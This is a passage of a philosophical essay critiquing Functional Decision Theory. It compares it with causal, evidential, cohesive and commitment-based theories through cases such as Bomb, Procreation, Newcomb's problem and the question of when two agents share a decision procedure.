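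It fails because UDT, like FDT with the transparent boxes, still uses an observation to determine which part of the policy applies. This usually gives the same result as updating, since what I would do if I discovered that I like hummus doesn't affect how likely I am to discover it, or what happens to me if I like avocado instead. In Bomb, however, what the agent would do if she saw a bomb affects how likely she is to see one, and in counterfactual mugging, what she would do on heads affects what she receives on tails. Only in problems with such links can the best act according to the prior look bad to someone who has updated.

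### Which prior, and why stay loyal to it?

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, developed a similar theory several years before FDT. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, and she should perform the act that belongs to the strategy with the highest value of:

CoEU(CS) = ic(w₁ : CS) × iu(w₁) + ic(w₂ : CS) × iu(w₂) + …

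CS is the proposition that she follows the strategy, w₁, w₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, and ic and iu are her initial credences and utilities. The colon is a placeholder, like the star in MacAskill's formula, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version.

Meacham saw that much depends on what "initial" credences are. He preferred to read them as the agent's "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. They could instead be the first credences she ever had, but he found it arbitrary to favour those over, say, her last. He also mentioned a suggestion that they might be the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

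In Procreation, these readings give different advice. A man is already alive when he forms his first credences, so by those credences staying childless is worth 100 and having a child is worth 60. Only a prior that leaves open whether he is born could favour having a child. Such a prior is not enough by itself, because on a causal version his strategy makes no difference to whether he is born. His strategy must also be evidence of what his father did, or, as FDT holds, the same function must determine both men's choices.

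Similarly, in Demski's constructions, which policy does best can depend on who is put into the problem. Schwarz includes only the sons of FDT fathers, while Heighn's Procreation\* includes whole families that each share a theory. A defender of FDT who rates policies by such a construction must also claim that the father's decision counts as a move by the son's procedure. Drawing a game tree that represents this claim doesn't show that it is true.

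Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He thinks it is hard to make this objection without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes that the standard theories are right. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, then an agent who follows that theory is doing what is reasonable. Meacham says we should accept the theory to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct.

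That is a fair reply, but if intuitive verdicts are the test, then the bomb and the one-dollar blackmailer count against the theory. Meacham himself lists some unwelcome verdicts. The most telling shows that a policy can rate highly under the prior and still be a poor guide for someone who won't keep to it. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go.

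Demski argues for loyalty on the grounds that the problem as stated already mentions the other possibilities, so one may insist on counting them. This works well as a rule for comparing decision theories. It is less persuasive as a reason for the woman facing the bomb, who isn't comparing theories and can do nothing for the versions of her that never saw a bomb.

### Rating acts and characters separately

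In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. This lets him keep much of the appeal of policies without giving up CDT's verdict on the act. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, an act utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but may do more good by following the rule "almost never lie" than by calculating.

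MacAskill's proposal, Global CDT, rates everything, including acts, characters, rules and dispositions, by its own causal consequences. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the right act, but the right character to have may still be a cooperative one, if other people can recognize it or if such dilemmas will recur. MacAskill would treat blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker in the same way. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, because the irrational act and the rational disposition that produced it are separate things.

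MacAskill doubts that FDT is even the best procedure, because nobody's brain could carry out its calculations from moment to moment and because which theory would serve a person best depends on her circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory one would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that if long-dead predictors had left her opaque boxes and he didn't know their contents, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT.

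Demski responds that Global CDT can also rate the output of an algorithm for a given input. "Left" has the best causal consequences of any output for the input "there is a bomb in Left", because the output also affects the prediction. Global CDT therefore agrees with FDT about the output but gives the opposite verdict on the act. Demski wants the verdicts at different levels to agree, so that the best procedures follow the best policies and the best policies consist of the best acts.

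It would be tidier if Global CDT's verdicts on acts and on character agreed, but the split needn't embarrass MacAskill, since act utilitarians have long accepted the same one. The drawback of his view is that nobody can follow all of its advice. In Bomb, it recommends taking Right, but a woman who does so isn't the sort of person it recommends being. Procreation has no such conflict, because neither the son's act nor his character had any effect on his father, and Global CDT recommends both staying childless and being someone who would.

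### Binding oneself

Another defence of CDT attributes the agent's bad outcome to an ability she lacks. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) illustrates this with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden. Whatever else she takes, accepting any given piece gives her more apple and makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many. If she is sure that none of her choices influences the later ones, CDT tells her to accept every piece, and God expels her.

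Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve has made no mistake. She would bind herself to stop after a million pieces if she could, and she suffers because she lacks that ability, not because she is irrational. They also deny that her choices could be irrational as a sequence if each is rational, because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times. A supporter of CDT can say the same of Parfit's hitchhiker, who would bind herself to pay if she could and is unlucky that she can't.

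Meacham thinks this excuse is too easy. A problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and doing well in that one doesn't help her in the one she faces. The excuse would be good if no decision theory could save an agent who can't bind herself. But cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop even if she has never bound herself or made a plan.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts, at least for argument's sake, that an ideally rational agent who knew about the predictor in time would bind herself to one-box. She would then take one box without deciding to, because binding would have turned her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. This gives CDT a way to explain why one-boxing looks so sensible. Schwarz noticed that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were reasoning as EDT does. Many came to agree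 that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They were moved by the thought that committing to one box would make the million likely to be there.

Binding can't help with anything that was settled before the agent could bind herself. In Meacham's example, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice before she is born. A CDT agent with a perfect ability to bind herself still takes both boxes, because nothing she does can affect the forecast. Likewise, nothing the son in Schwarz's procreation problem does can affect his father's choice.

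### Dispositions and plans

Some philosophers have tried to show that the bound agent's act is itself rational, so she need not become an automaton. Gauthier tried this with his early view, under which Parfit's islander was right to keep her coconut. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, which relies on plans instead of dispositions, an agent who has adopted a good plan may rationally carry it out even when she would now prefer to drop it.

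The obvious doubt about resolute choice is whether a rational agent can choose against her present preferences. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that she can. Some hold that it is rational not to reopen a settled question. Others evaluate ways of deliberating separately from actions, and argue that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating. This argument is close to Demski's, and a critic will object to the same step, because the benefits of a way of deliberating are a reason to have it, but a further premise is needed to make them a reason for each act it produces.

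Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to repair Gauthier's version of the theory. Fisher concedes that arguments from intuition give no strong reason to prefer the theory to CDT, but argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality. A reader of a blog post about FDT explained how the theory might handle counterfactual mugging. The agent considers a "critical point" before the coin lands and asks which disposition an ideally rational agent would have adopted with the information available then. Paying had the higher expected value at that point, so the agent pays, even if they hadn't thought about the case at the time.

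These theories come apart when a threat arrives without warning. Suppose that an accurate blackmailer demands $10,000, as in the game tree, and that the target had never considered what she would do:

| | Unexpected blackmail | Procreation |
|---|---|---|
| Global CDT | Right act: pay. Right character: refuse | Stay childless |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Pay, as she has no plan to refuse | Stay childless |
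| Gauthier's early view | Refuse | Stay childless |
| Fisher's theory, with the critical point before the prediction | Refuse | Stay childless |
| Evidential cohesive theory, with ur-priors | Refuse | Have a child, if his strategy is evidence of his father's |
| FDT | Refuse | Have a child |

So one can judge acts by dispositions, and accept being ruined by a blackmailer, without accepting FDT's advice to the son, because his disposition did not benefit him. FDT's verdict in Procreation also requires linking the son's choice to his father's by something other than causation, and counting possibilities in which the son never existed.

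### Would a CDT agent convert?

FDT's defenders often point out that agents who follow other theories would choose to give them up. In 1982, Brian Skyrms proposed testing a decision theory by using it to choose which theory to follow from then on, and seeing whether it recommends itself. Meacham limits the test to agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same desires, and follow the chosen theory reliably. EDT fails even this limited test in the transparent boxes problem, where an EDT agent who has not yet seen the boxes would rather be a committed one-boxer. CDT fails it in Satan's Apple. Demski claims that CDT and EDT agents would choose FDT for many of the problems in the 2017 paper, and that an FDT agent would also choose FDT.

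A CDT agent wouldn't quite choose FDT, though. Suppose that at noon she can decide how to reason for the rest of her life. One predictor examined her at nine in the morning, and another will examine her at three. She commits to one-boxing for the afternoon predictor, because her decision will cause its forecast, and to two-boxing for the morning predictor, because its forecast already exists. An FDT agent one-boxes for both. Yudkowsky calls the CDT agent's new theory "Son-of-CDT" and says that agents who use it lose every race to commit first.

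CDT implies this arrangement, though it sounds peculiar. The argument from self-endorsement may therefore be a problem for a CDT agent who is going to meet blackmailers, but it gives Schwarz's son no reason to abandon CDT, because his father's decision, like the morning forecast, is already in the past.

The critics also deny that an act is rational just because it comes from a desirable disposition. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a certain level of rationality. Everyone would then have reason to become less rational, but their thinking would still be muddled. A commenter replied that theories like FDT are meant for a world that responds to what people do, not to how they think. That restriction is reasonable, and it excludes the demon case. Parfit's islander, however, dies after ignoring a threat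 that came from a slip of memory. The restriction doesn't exclude her case, because the man who threatened her cared about what she would do.

Whether a theory endorses itself seems to be useful evidence about whether to adopt it, but weak evidence about whether its verdicts are correct. The rule "obey this rule, whatever happens" would also endorse itself. If an agent at the second stage of the blackmail asks why she should refuse, one can answer that she would earlier have wanted to be someone who refuses, but she would have wanted this in order to avoid the situation she is now in.

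### FDT as a theory of commitment

In July 2026, the blogger Schmied, who also rewrote Bomb as Bomb\*, proposed that both sides had misdescribed the dispute. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it pays the driver in the desert and refuses the blackmailer. When she faces the bomb, she weeps, curses the predictor and takes Left, because she can't bring herself to betray her past self. Schmied suggests calling the study of what such a commitment covers "commitment theory" and reserving "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational.

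Commitment theory concedes the critics' main point, that taking Left is irrational even if it would be good to be the kind of person who takes it. Wei Dai objected to this concession in the comments. Dai would rather settle what "rational" means than make FDT's advice more palatable, and saw no reason to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational without first ruling out the simpler view that one should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments, and that the proposal was meant partly to start a conversation. Schmied's *Decision theory and metaphysics* also treats commitment theory as a starting point, and holds that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments.

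The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied to Schmied that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT correctly identifies the rational decision algorithm. He takes Newcomb problems to show that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. Schmied disagreed, because people who hold FDT believe that the act it recommends is correct.

Other readers doubted that anyone could make so strong a commitment. One would pay a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self but would not burn to death for him: "forget it, my past self is on his own." Another rewrote the story's ending so that the agent takes Right. She reasons that the predictor knows her better than she knows herself, and that the bomb probably means her commitment was never as firm as she had supposed. This ending is more sensible than the original, because almost anyone who sees that bomb should think it much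 more likely that she overestimated her resolve than that the predictor made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake.

Schmied says that commitment theory gives the same concrete recommendations as FDT. Yudkowsky's point about Son-of-CDT suggests otherwise, because a commitment can influence only predictions made after it. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough to distinguish making the great commitment from adopting FDT. That is probably true of predictors, but a father who followed FDT needn't have predicted anything about his son. One of Schmied's readers thought that the commitment would make people set aside only what they learn after making it, and welcomed this because it avoids the "truly insane stuff like 'controlling whether you exist'". On that reading, Schwarz's son can make the great commitment, keep it for life,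 and never have a child.

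## Which agents run the same decision procedure?

A son who follows FDT, rather than a commitment he once made, has to ask whether his father's decision came from the same procedure as his own. If so, FDT may tell him to have a child; otherwise, he can stay childless. An agent facing a twin, a blackmailer or a live bomb has to ask the same kind of question, and nobody has a general method for answering it. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such a method "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

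### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is often no answer to whether two agents run the same decision procedure. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, but is otherwise identical. If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign of the result, which is a different algorithm. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the two machines run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines determines which description is correct. He concludes that it is also indeterminate whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore whether FDT recommends one box or two.

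Some defenders answer that the calculators match once one relabels their outputs. Pragmatic FDT, a version of the theory from July 2026, makes this exact. If one system computes the function f and another computes g, they match when some reversible relabelling φ gives

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that matters. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of each output.

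An FDT agent doesn't need to decide whether two matching systems run "the same" algorithm. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336, the ordinary calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one −7337, whatever the foreigners mean by the sign. The agent could use a similar link with a twin who runs her procedure and then does the opposite. If she supposes that the procedure returns "cooperate", she must suppose that he defects. MacAskill expects his objection to apply to dependence as well as sameness, but his calculator example doesn't show that it does.

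His better argument is that matches are too easy to find. Most accounts of physical computation require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and a process can have many such mappings. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure, then supposing that the procedure had a different output would mean supposing a different economy. The problem is worst for a choice that someone makes only once. A coin that landed heads yesterday perfectly matches a choice of one box if we relabel "heads" as "one box".

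A reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, which repeats MacAskill's argument, recommended an account by the philosopher David Chalmers that rules out matches of this kind. According to Chalmers, a system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the computation's parts and its causal structure would take it through the right steps from every state the computation allows, including states that never occur. The coin fails this test because nothing in it would have responded to a different problem. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement many computations at once, so some unwanted matches may remain, but a match with the US economy would be very unlikely. His account helps less with a predictor whose model of the agent is only roughly right, because it gives no way to determine how closely two different computations are linked.

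In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski doubts that the links between procedures have to be objective. A Bayesian already treats the probabilities in a decision problem as the agent's own, and could treat these links the same way. Demski admits that the extra indeterminacy is still a drawback, and it looks like a serious one. If the links are a matter of opinion, it can be right for one son to have a child and wrong for another, even though they have the same evidence about their fathers and neither has made a mistake. This makes Procreation less of a problem for FDT, but it also means that an FDT agent who sees no link with her predictor can take both boxes.

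### Predictors who know very little

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't literally implement the agent's decision function, but has an accurate mental representation of it. MacAskill replies that most predictors would have no such representation. The predictor might know only the agent's nationality, and that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Or the predictor might know how the agent has acted in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. A predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem. On the most natural interpretation, FDT treats correlations like these as merely statistical, so it fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem that is supposed to motivate it.

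Demski doesn't think FDT has to recommend one-boxing in every such case. On Demski's view, some problems are Newcomb problems for an EDT agent but not for an FDT agent, and the reverse is true of the transparent boxes. The link between an agent's choice and the prediction might also be weak. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it affects how they reason about boxes. If a Scottish agent who read it supposes that she chooses differently, she might have to suppose that the other readers do too. But a change in 10% of Scots would rarely change what the predictor expects of Scots in general.

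MacAskill answers that if FDT two-boxes against such predictors, it loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That is probably true for people who one-box because one-boxers get rich, but Neal would one-box only if the predictor simulated a person's thoughts. FDT one-boxes in much the same cases, although Neal reaches his conclusion through CDT.

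The paper on pragmatic FDT points out that, in the nationality case, if the Scots one-box because they follow FDT and the predictor looks only at nationality, they overestimate the predictor. Each of them could take both boxes and still find the million. Once enough of them noticed this, the predictor would have to stop relying on nationality.

### Similar twins and a father with different information

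The doubt Bentham's Bulldog raises about brothers applies to any twin who is not a perfect copy. He understands how likely such a twin is to cooperate, given that he himself cooperates, but he can't see what further fact there could be about how closely their algorithms are linked.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalises partial similarity using learning agents that consider hypotheses on which they share some subroutines with other agents. An agent's beliefs about its own policy then affect its beliefs about what the others will do, and an agent that recognises its opponent as a perfect copy can rationally cooperate. This shows how an agent could discover a partial match without being told. However, the links between agents are ordinary beliefs about who behaves like whom, so the approach looks closer to EDT than to FDT.

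Bentham's Bulldog also imagines a twin who is psychologically identical to him until the moment of the dilemma, and who then defects. He would do best to defect too. But if he defects, the two are running the same algorithm, so he should cooperate, and if he cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so he should defect. The puzzle depends on giving him information that his twin lacks. If he knows that his twin has defected, their procedures have different inputs, and FDT can recommend defecting. If he doesn't know, it recommends cooperating. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates this reply and asks what he has most "objective reason" to do, regardless of what he knows. That question is outside the scope of FDT, which, like its rivals, is a theory of what to do given what one knows.

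The father also had different information from his son. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula picks out FDT's output for a particular model of the world and set of observations. Read strictly, it treats the father's output and the son's as separate. Before she can start, the agent has to be given a separate graph that specifies what else changes when an output changes. The formula therefore leaves open whether the father's choice changes with the son's.

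Their examples suggest a fairly loose standard. In one, an agent would gain $1,000,000 in utility from getting fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but each visit she skips is worth $1,000 to her. A CDT agent skips every time, because he doesn't think going today will cause his future selves to go. An FDT agent goes, because if there are no relevant differences between this week's decision and next week's, she should expect to choose the same way both times. Yet her information will be different next week, since she will know the new date and her legs may ache. If such differences don't matter, it is hard to see why the father's should, unless they bear on the decision itself.

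The most relevant difference would be in what each man believed about his own father, which is where the regress in Procreation arises. A defender can use that difference to separate the two decisions. She can't just point out that no two people have exactly the same information, because that would also separate the ten voters whom Yudkowsky and Soares expect to vote together.

### Where the advice switches

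MacAskill thinks that any line between predictors and mere correlations will be arbitrary. Suppose that some physical process makes people inclined to one-box and also leads to money being in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone examines the process, sees that it will make a person one-box, and therefore fills that person's box. FDT's followers will presumably want to one-box, but MacAskill doesn't see why it should matter so much that another agent was involved. The process itself could also be made gradually more like a predictor, and at some stage a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

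Demski replies that a very small change can reverse the advice of any rule for maximising utility. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, the agent should take the second, but a very small change in these values could make the first act better. CDT's advice can also switch when a small change affects what causes what.

This answer works only if the link between agent and predictor comes in degrees. Let s be the probability that the prediction varies with the output of her procedure, and suppose that otherwise it stays the same whatever she does. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing beats two-boxing by:

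s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

FDT's advice switches when s is 0.001. Near that point the two options are almost equally good, so her choice hardly matters, as in Demski's example. But suppose that a system either runs her procedure or doesn't, and that adding one component can raise s from 0 to 0.98. The advantage then goes from $1,000 for two-boxing to $979,000 for one-boxing. Ordinary maximising doesn't explain a jump like that.

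An agent might avoid the jump by being unsure whether the system runs her procedure. Her confidence could rise gradually as the system became more sophisticated, even if it started running her procedure all at once. MacAskill would say there is no fact for her to be unsure about. A defender can therefore better answer both of his objections by saying that dependence itself comes in degrees, as an imperfect calculator's dependence on the correct sum seems to.

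### Supposing that a function returns something else

Even if the agent knows exactly which systems run her decision procedure, she still has to suppose that it returns an output it doesn't actually return. Schwarz has three worries about this.

One problem is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. If an FDT agent's suppositions work in the same way, and FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. The agent can't compare options on that basis. MacAskill has a similar worry about worlds in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Physics depends on mathematics, so the closest such world might not contain atoms or boxes.

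*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to turn this into an advantage. If everything is provable on a false supposition about FDT, an agent could rule out any supposition on which everything is provable, leaving only the option that FDT really recommends. The blog post says this probably won't work. A basic problem is that FDT is supposed to arrive at its recommendation by comparing options. The filter leaves nothing to compare and would pass whatever option the procedure returned, however bad.

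Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. Similarly, an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know what her procedure returns. She could therefore ask how likely the box is to be full given that her procedure returns "one box", which avoids impossible suppositions.

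Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Suppose that a gene makes people likely to two-box, and that the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that her procedure returns "one box" would make an agent more confident that she lacks the gene, so she would one-box, which FDT's proponents don't want. She might instead count only what her output indicates about other algorithms. But Bentham's Bulldog then imagines an algorithm that detects the smoking lesion, damages the health of anyone who has it, and makes them more likely to smoke. Her not smoking would indicate that this algorithm's output was harmless, so she would abstain. He seems to be right that the distinction FDT needs can't be drawn from evidence alone.

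Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. When the agent supposes that FDT returns "two boxes", she presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But if FDT in fact returns "one box", the axioms entail that the supposition is false. She would then give probability 1 both to the axioms and to something they rule out, which no ordinary probability function allows. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility from constraints on preference and belief, applies to FDT, but the theorem assumes that suppositions leave the probabilities coherent.

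Demski points to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It doesn't require an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows, so it removes part of Schwarz's objection. But Demski says researchers have so far used it only to define a conditional that resembles EDT's, which doesn't behave like FDT in general.

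Schwarz's remaining worry is about which of the procedure's other outputs stay fixed when one changes. He avoided this difficulty in Procreation by giving father and son the same choice. Suppose that a predictor works out what an agent would do with $1,000 in the transparent box, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would leave the $1,000. When the real agent arrives, the transparent box holds $900,000. If her two outputs can differ, she should one-box when the transparent box holds $1,000 and two-box when it holds $900,000, and she collects $1,900,000. If they have to change together, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing only $900,000, so FDT tells her to one-box. She would then give up $900,000 because of the advantages of leaving $1,000 in a different problem.

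*Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several things one might mean by supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might be normal except for that pair of numbers, the plus sign might mean subtraction, or the numeral 1048 might refer to another number. Each would affect other sums differently. Similarly, FDT could return "two boxes" because it had a single exception, because it compared options differently, or because "FDT" named another theory. Only the single exception would leave FDT's other outputs unchanged.

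FDT's defenders often reply that CDT faces the same problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent imagines her action changing while her decision function stays the same, which is also impossible. Schwarz denies this. He thinks that when we ask what would happen if she took one box, we imagine her decision function returning "one box" too. Demski argued that CDT ultimately can't avoid the problem, because physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument as too quick. So CDT may also have difficulties with deterministic agents, but nobody has shown they are as bad as FDT's.

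### Pragmatic FDT

The author of pragmatic FDT doesn't try to define sameness or to give a theory of impossible suppositions. The agent looks for matches that she can establish and use, and otherwise follows CDT. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for parts of the world that probably match her own decision process, up to relabelling.
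3. For each match, she finds the rule that would do best if adopting it also fixed how the matching process behaves. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, she assumes that the world ignores her, as CDT does.
4. If the best rule beats the baseline, she adopts it. If no rule does, she follows CDT.

An agent can use ordinary methods to find out which other agents run the same decision procedure. A copy or a faithful simulation is easy to recognise. Two programs that do the same task can match even if their code differs. A partial match may be enough, as when two negotiators from the same culture respond alike to an insultingly low offer. The agent can also test whether two processes ever diverge, and check a predictor's record with randomised trials.

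In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent would think the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty if nothing in the predictor matched her decision process. Her baseline is then to take both boxes, which is worth $501,000. If she is 99% sure that the predictor's simulation matches her decision process, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $500,000, or $995,000, so she takes one box. With these payoffs, she would one-box whenever she thought a match more than 0.2% likely. If the predictor looked at a gene instead, she would find no match, because nothing suggests that the gene would change with her decision, and she would take both boxes.

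In Procreation, the result of the four steps depends on when the son calculates his baseline. He already exists, so staying childless is worth 100 under CDT. If his father's reasoning matches his own, the best rule is "procreate", which is worth 60. This is below the baseline, so he stays childless however closely their reasoning matches. Taken literally, pragmatic FDT therefore avoids Schwarz's counterexample.

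On the same literal reading, an agent who sees two full boxes has a baseline of $1,001,000, which one-boxing can't beat, so she takes both. Likewise, a hitchhiker who has reached the city keeps her money. But an agent who sees a bomb in Left has a baseline of −$100. If she is sure enough that the predictor's simulation matches her, she expects Left to cost nothing, so she takes it and burns. In effect, this agent sets aside what she sees when it is bad news and relies on it when it is good news. Some people might accept that policy for blackmail, but a hitchhiker who follows it is left in the desert, and it still leads to the worst result in Bomb.

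The author seems to want the hitchhiker to become someone who will pay. That requires him to calculate his baseline before the rescue. If the son likewise calculates his baseline before taking his own existence into account, he procreates whenever the match is more than 40% likely, as under ordinary FDT.

The son might still fail to establish that his decision procedure matches his father's. He can't observe his father's decision changing with his own, just as he couldn't observe a gene changing with it. But participants in Newcomb's problem can't observe a past prediction changing either, and they rely on other trials. If the father is still alive, the son could test both of them on new dilemmas and see whether they ever disagree. He could also read whatever his father wrote while deciding. A father who carefully followed the same published theory would probably count as a partial match,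 which is enough for the son if it covers this decision.

### A strict standard or a loose one

A defender might hope to avoid Procreation by being strict about sameness. Under a strict standard, two decisions are linked only if the same function receives the same input. Under a loose one, similar reasoning about a similar problem is enough. With the usual payoffs, FDT's recommendations would be roughly as follows:

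| Who else is involved | Strict standard | Loose standard |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor with a faithful simulation | Take one box | Take one box |
| A shrewd person who imagines the agent's reasoning | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| A predictor who knows only her nationality | Take both boxes | Usually take both boxes |
| A similar but not identical twin | Defect | Cooperate |
| A father with the same theory but different information | Stay childless | Have a child, if the link is strong enough |

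A drawback of the strict standard is that an FDT agent would take both boxes against nearly any predictor she could actually meet, and would cooperate only with exact copies. The standard also doesn't fully deal with Procreation. Schwarz can restore the link between father and son by changing the story so that nobody can tell which generation he belongs to, because the two then have the same input.

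If links come in degrees, the loose standard is less bad for FDT than it first looks. With the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares use, one-boxing against a predictor or cooperating with a twin requires a link of only 0.1%. With the figures used for Schwarz's son, procreating requires a link of 40%. A son who thought his reasoning had a 20% link with his father's would stay childless, but he would still one-box against a predictor with a 20% link to him. So in a wide range of cases, one standard can give both answers that most defenders want.

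Schwarz can describe a son whose link with his father is stronger. To exclude that son, a defender of FDT needs a difference between a father and a predictor other than the strength of the link. The obvious one is that the predictor was trying to work out what the agent would do, while the father was only deciding for himself. If FDT counted only systems that model the agent, it could recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without counting fathers. But twins in separate rooms don't model each other, and neither do the ten voters, so the defender would have to give up cooperation in both cases or find another argument for it. Otherwise, the defender seems committed to saying that a son should have a child when his father is enough like him.

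### No verdicts and absurd verdicts

Bentham's Bulldog argues both that FDT gives no verdicts and that its verdicts are absurd. Taken literally, these charges conflict, because a theory that recommends nothing can't recommend burning to death. He is more careful than his title suggests, however, and writes of the judgements that FDT "supposedly" gives. He can combine the charges consistently by arguing that FDT gives terrible advice in some cases if there are facts about what would follow from a different output, and no advice if there aren't. But he can't then count giving no verdict and giving an absurd one as two separate faults in the same case.

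Deciding which agents run the same decision procedure is most awkward for FDT when the same kind of fact supports both a verdict its defenders like, such as cooperation between twins, and one they don't, such as the verdict in Procreation. Bentham's Bulldog makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated, so he can accept that FDT has some merit for identical twins.

Bomb is different because the absurdity doesn't depend on a controversial link. UDT recommends Left without any impossible suppositions. A precise account of algorithms would therefore answer the charge that FDT gives no verdicts, but FDT's defenders would still have to defend taking Left.

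Defenders can also conflate the two issues. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, maintains that FDT "does actually give the right answers", but leaves others to answer the objection that nobody has defined what would follow from a different output. That is reasonable for a case with an exact simulation, where almost everyone agrees on what FDT recommends, but less so for a case with a brother or a shrewd human predictor, where FDT gives no answer until someone specifies how strongly that person's decision procedure is linked to the agent's.

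## What makes a decision problem a fair test?

Defenders of FDT argue that its answers are right and that its followers end up with more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the second claim the main reason to adopt FDT. Whether it is true depends on which problems one counts. If a mind reader paid $1,000,000 to everyone who followed EDT, EDT's followers would end up richest, but nobody would have learned anything about how to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares give this example and concede that no theory can beat every other in all settings, so they limit their claim to what they call fair problems.

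### The definition

Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all such problems, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses. The draft that Schwarz refereed contained the more careful claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals and often better, which allows for the many problems on which the theories agree.

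Some restriction is clearly necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", on which an agent should take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It is a terrible theory, but its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Bentham's Bulldog similarly imagines a government that tortures people who believe in FDT. Its citizens have a good reason not to believe in FDT, but the government tortures believers whatever they choose, so the case is no evidence about whether FDT's recommendations are good.

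The requirement of accurate beliefs is also easy to defend. A comment under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes an agent who is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. Someone who always does the opposite of what CDT recommends gets $10, but only because of the lie.

The requirement about behaviour is more controversial. It excludes a predictor who scans an agent's brain, finds that he follows CDT and punishes him for it. It is supposed to allow Newcomb's predictor, who doesn't care why anyone takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." They add that agents have a say in what they do, even though they may have none in which decision procedure they run.

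### Newcomb's Revenge

In 2022, Schwarz described a problem called Newcomb's Revenge. An agent faces the usual two boxes, but a demon has predicted what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would two-box there, and nothing if it predicted that she would one-box.

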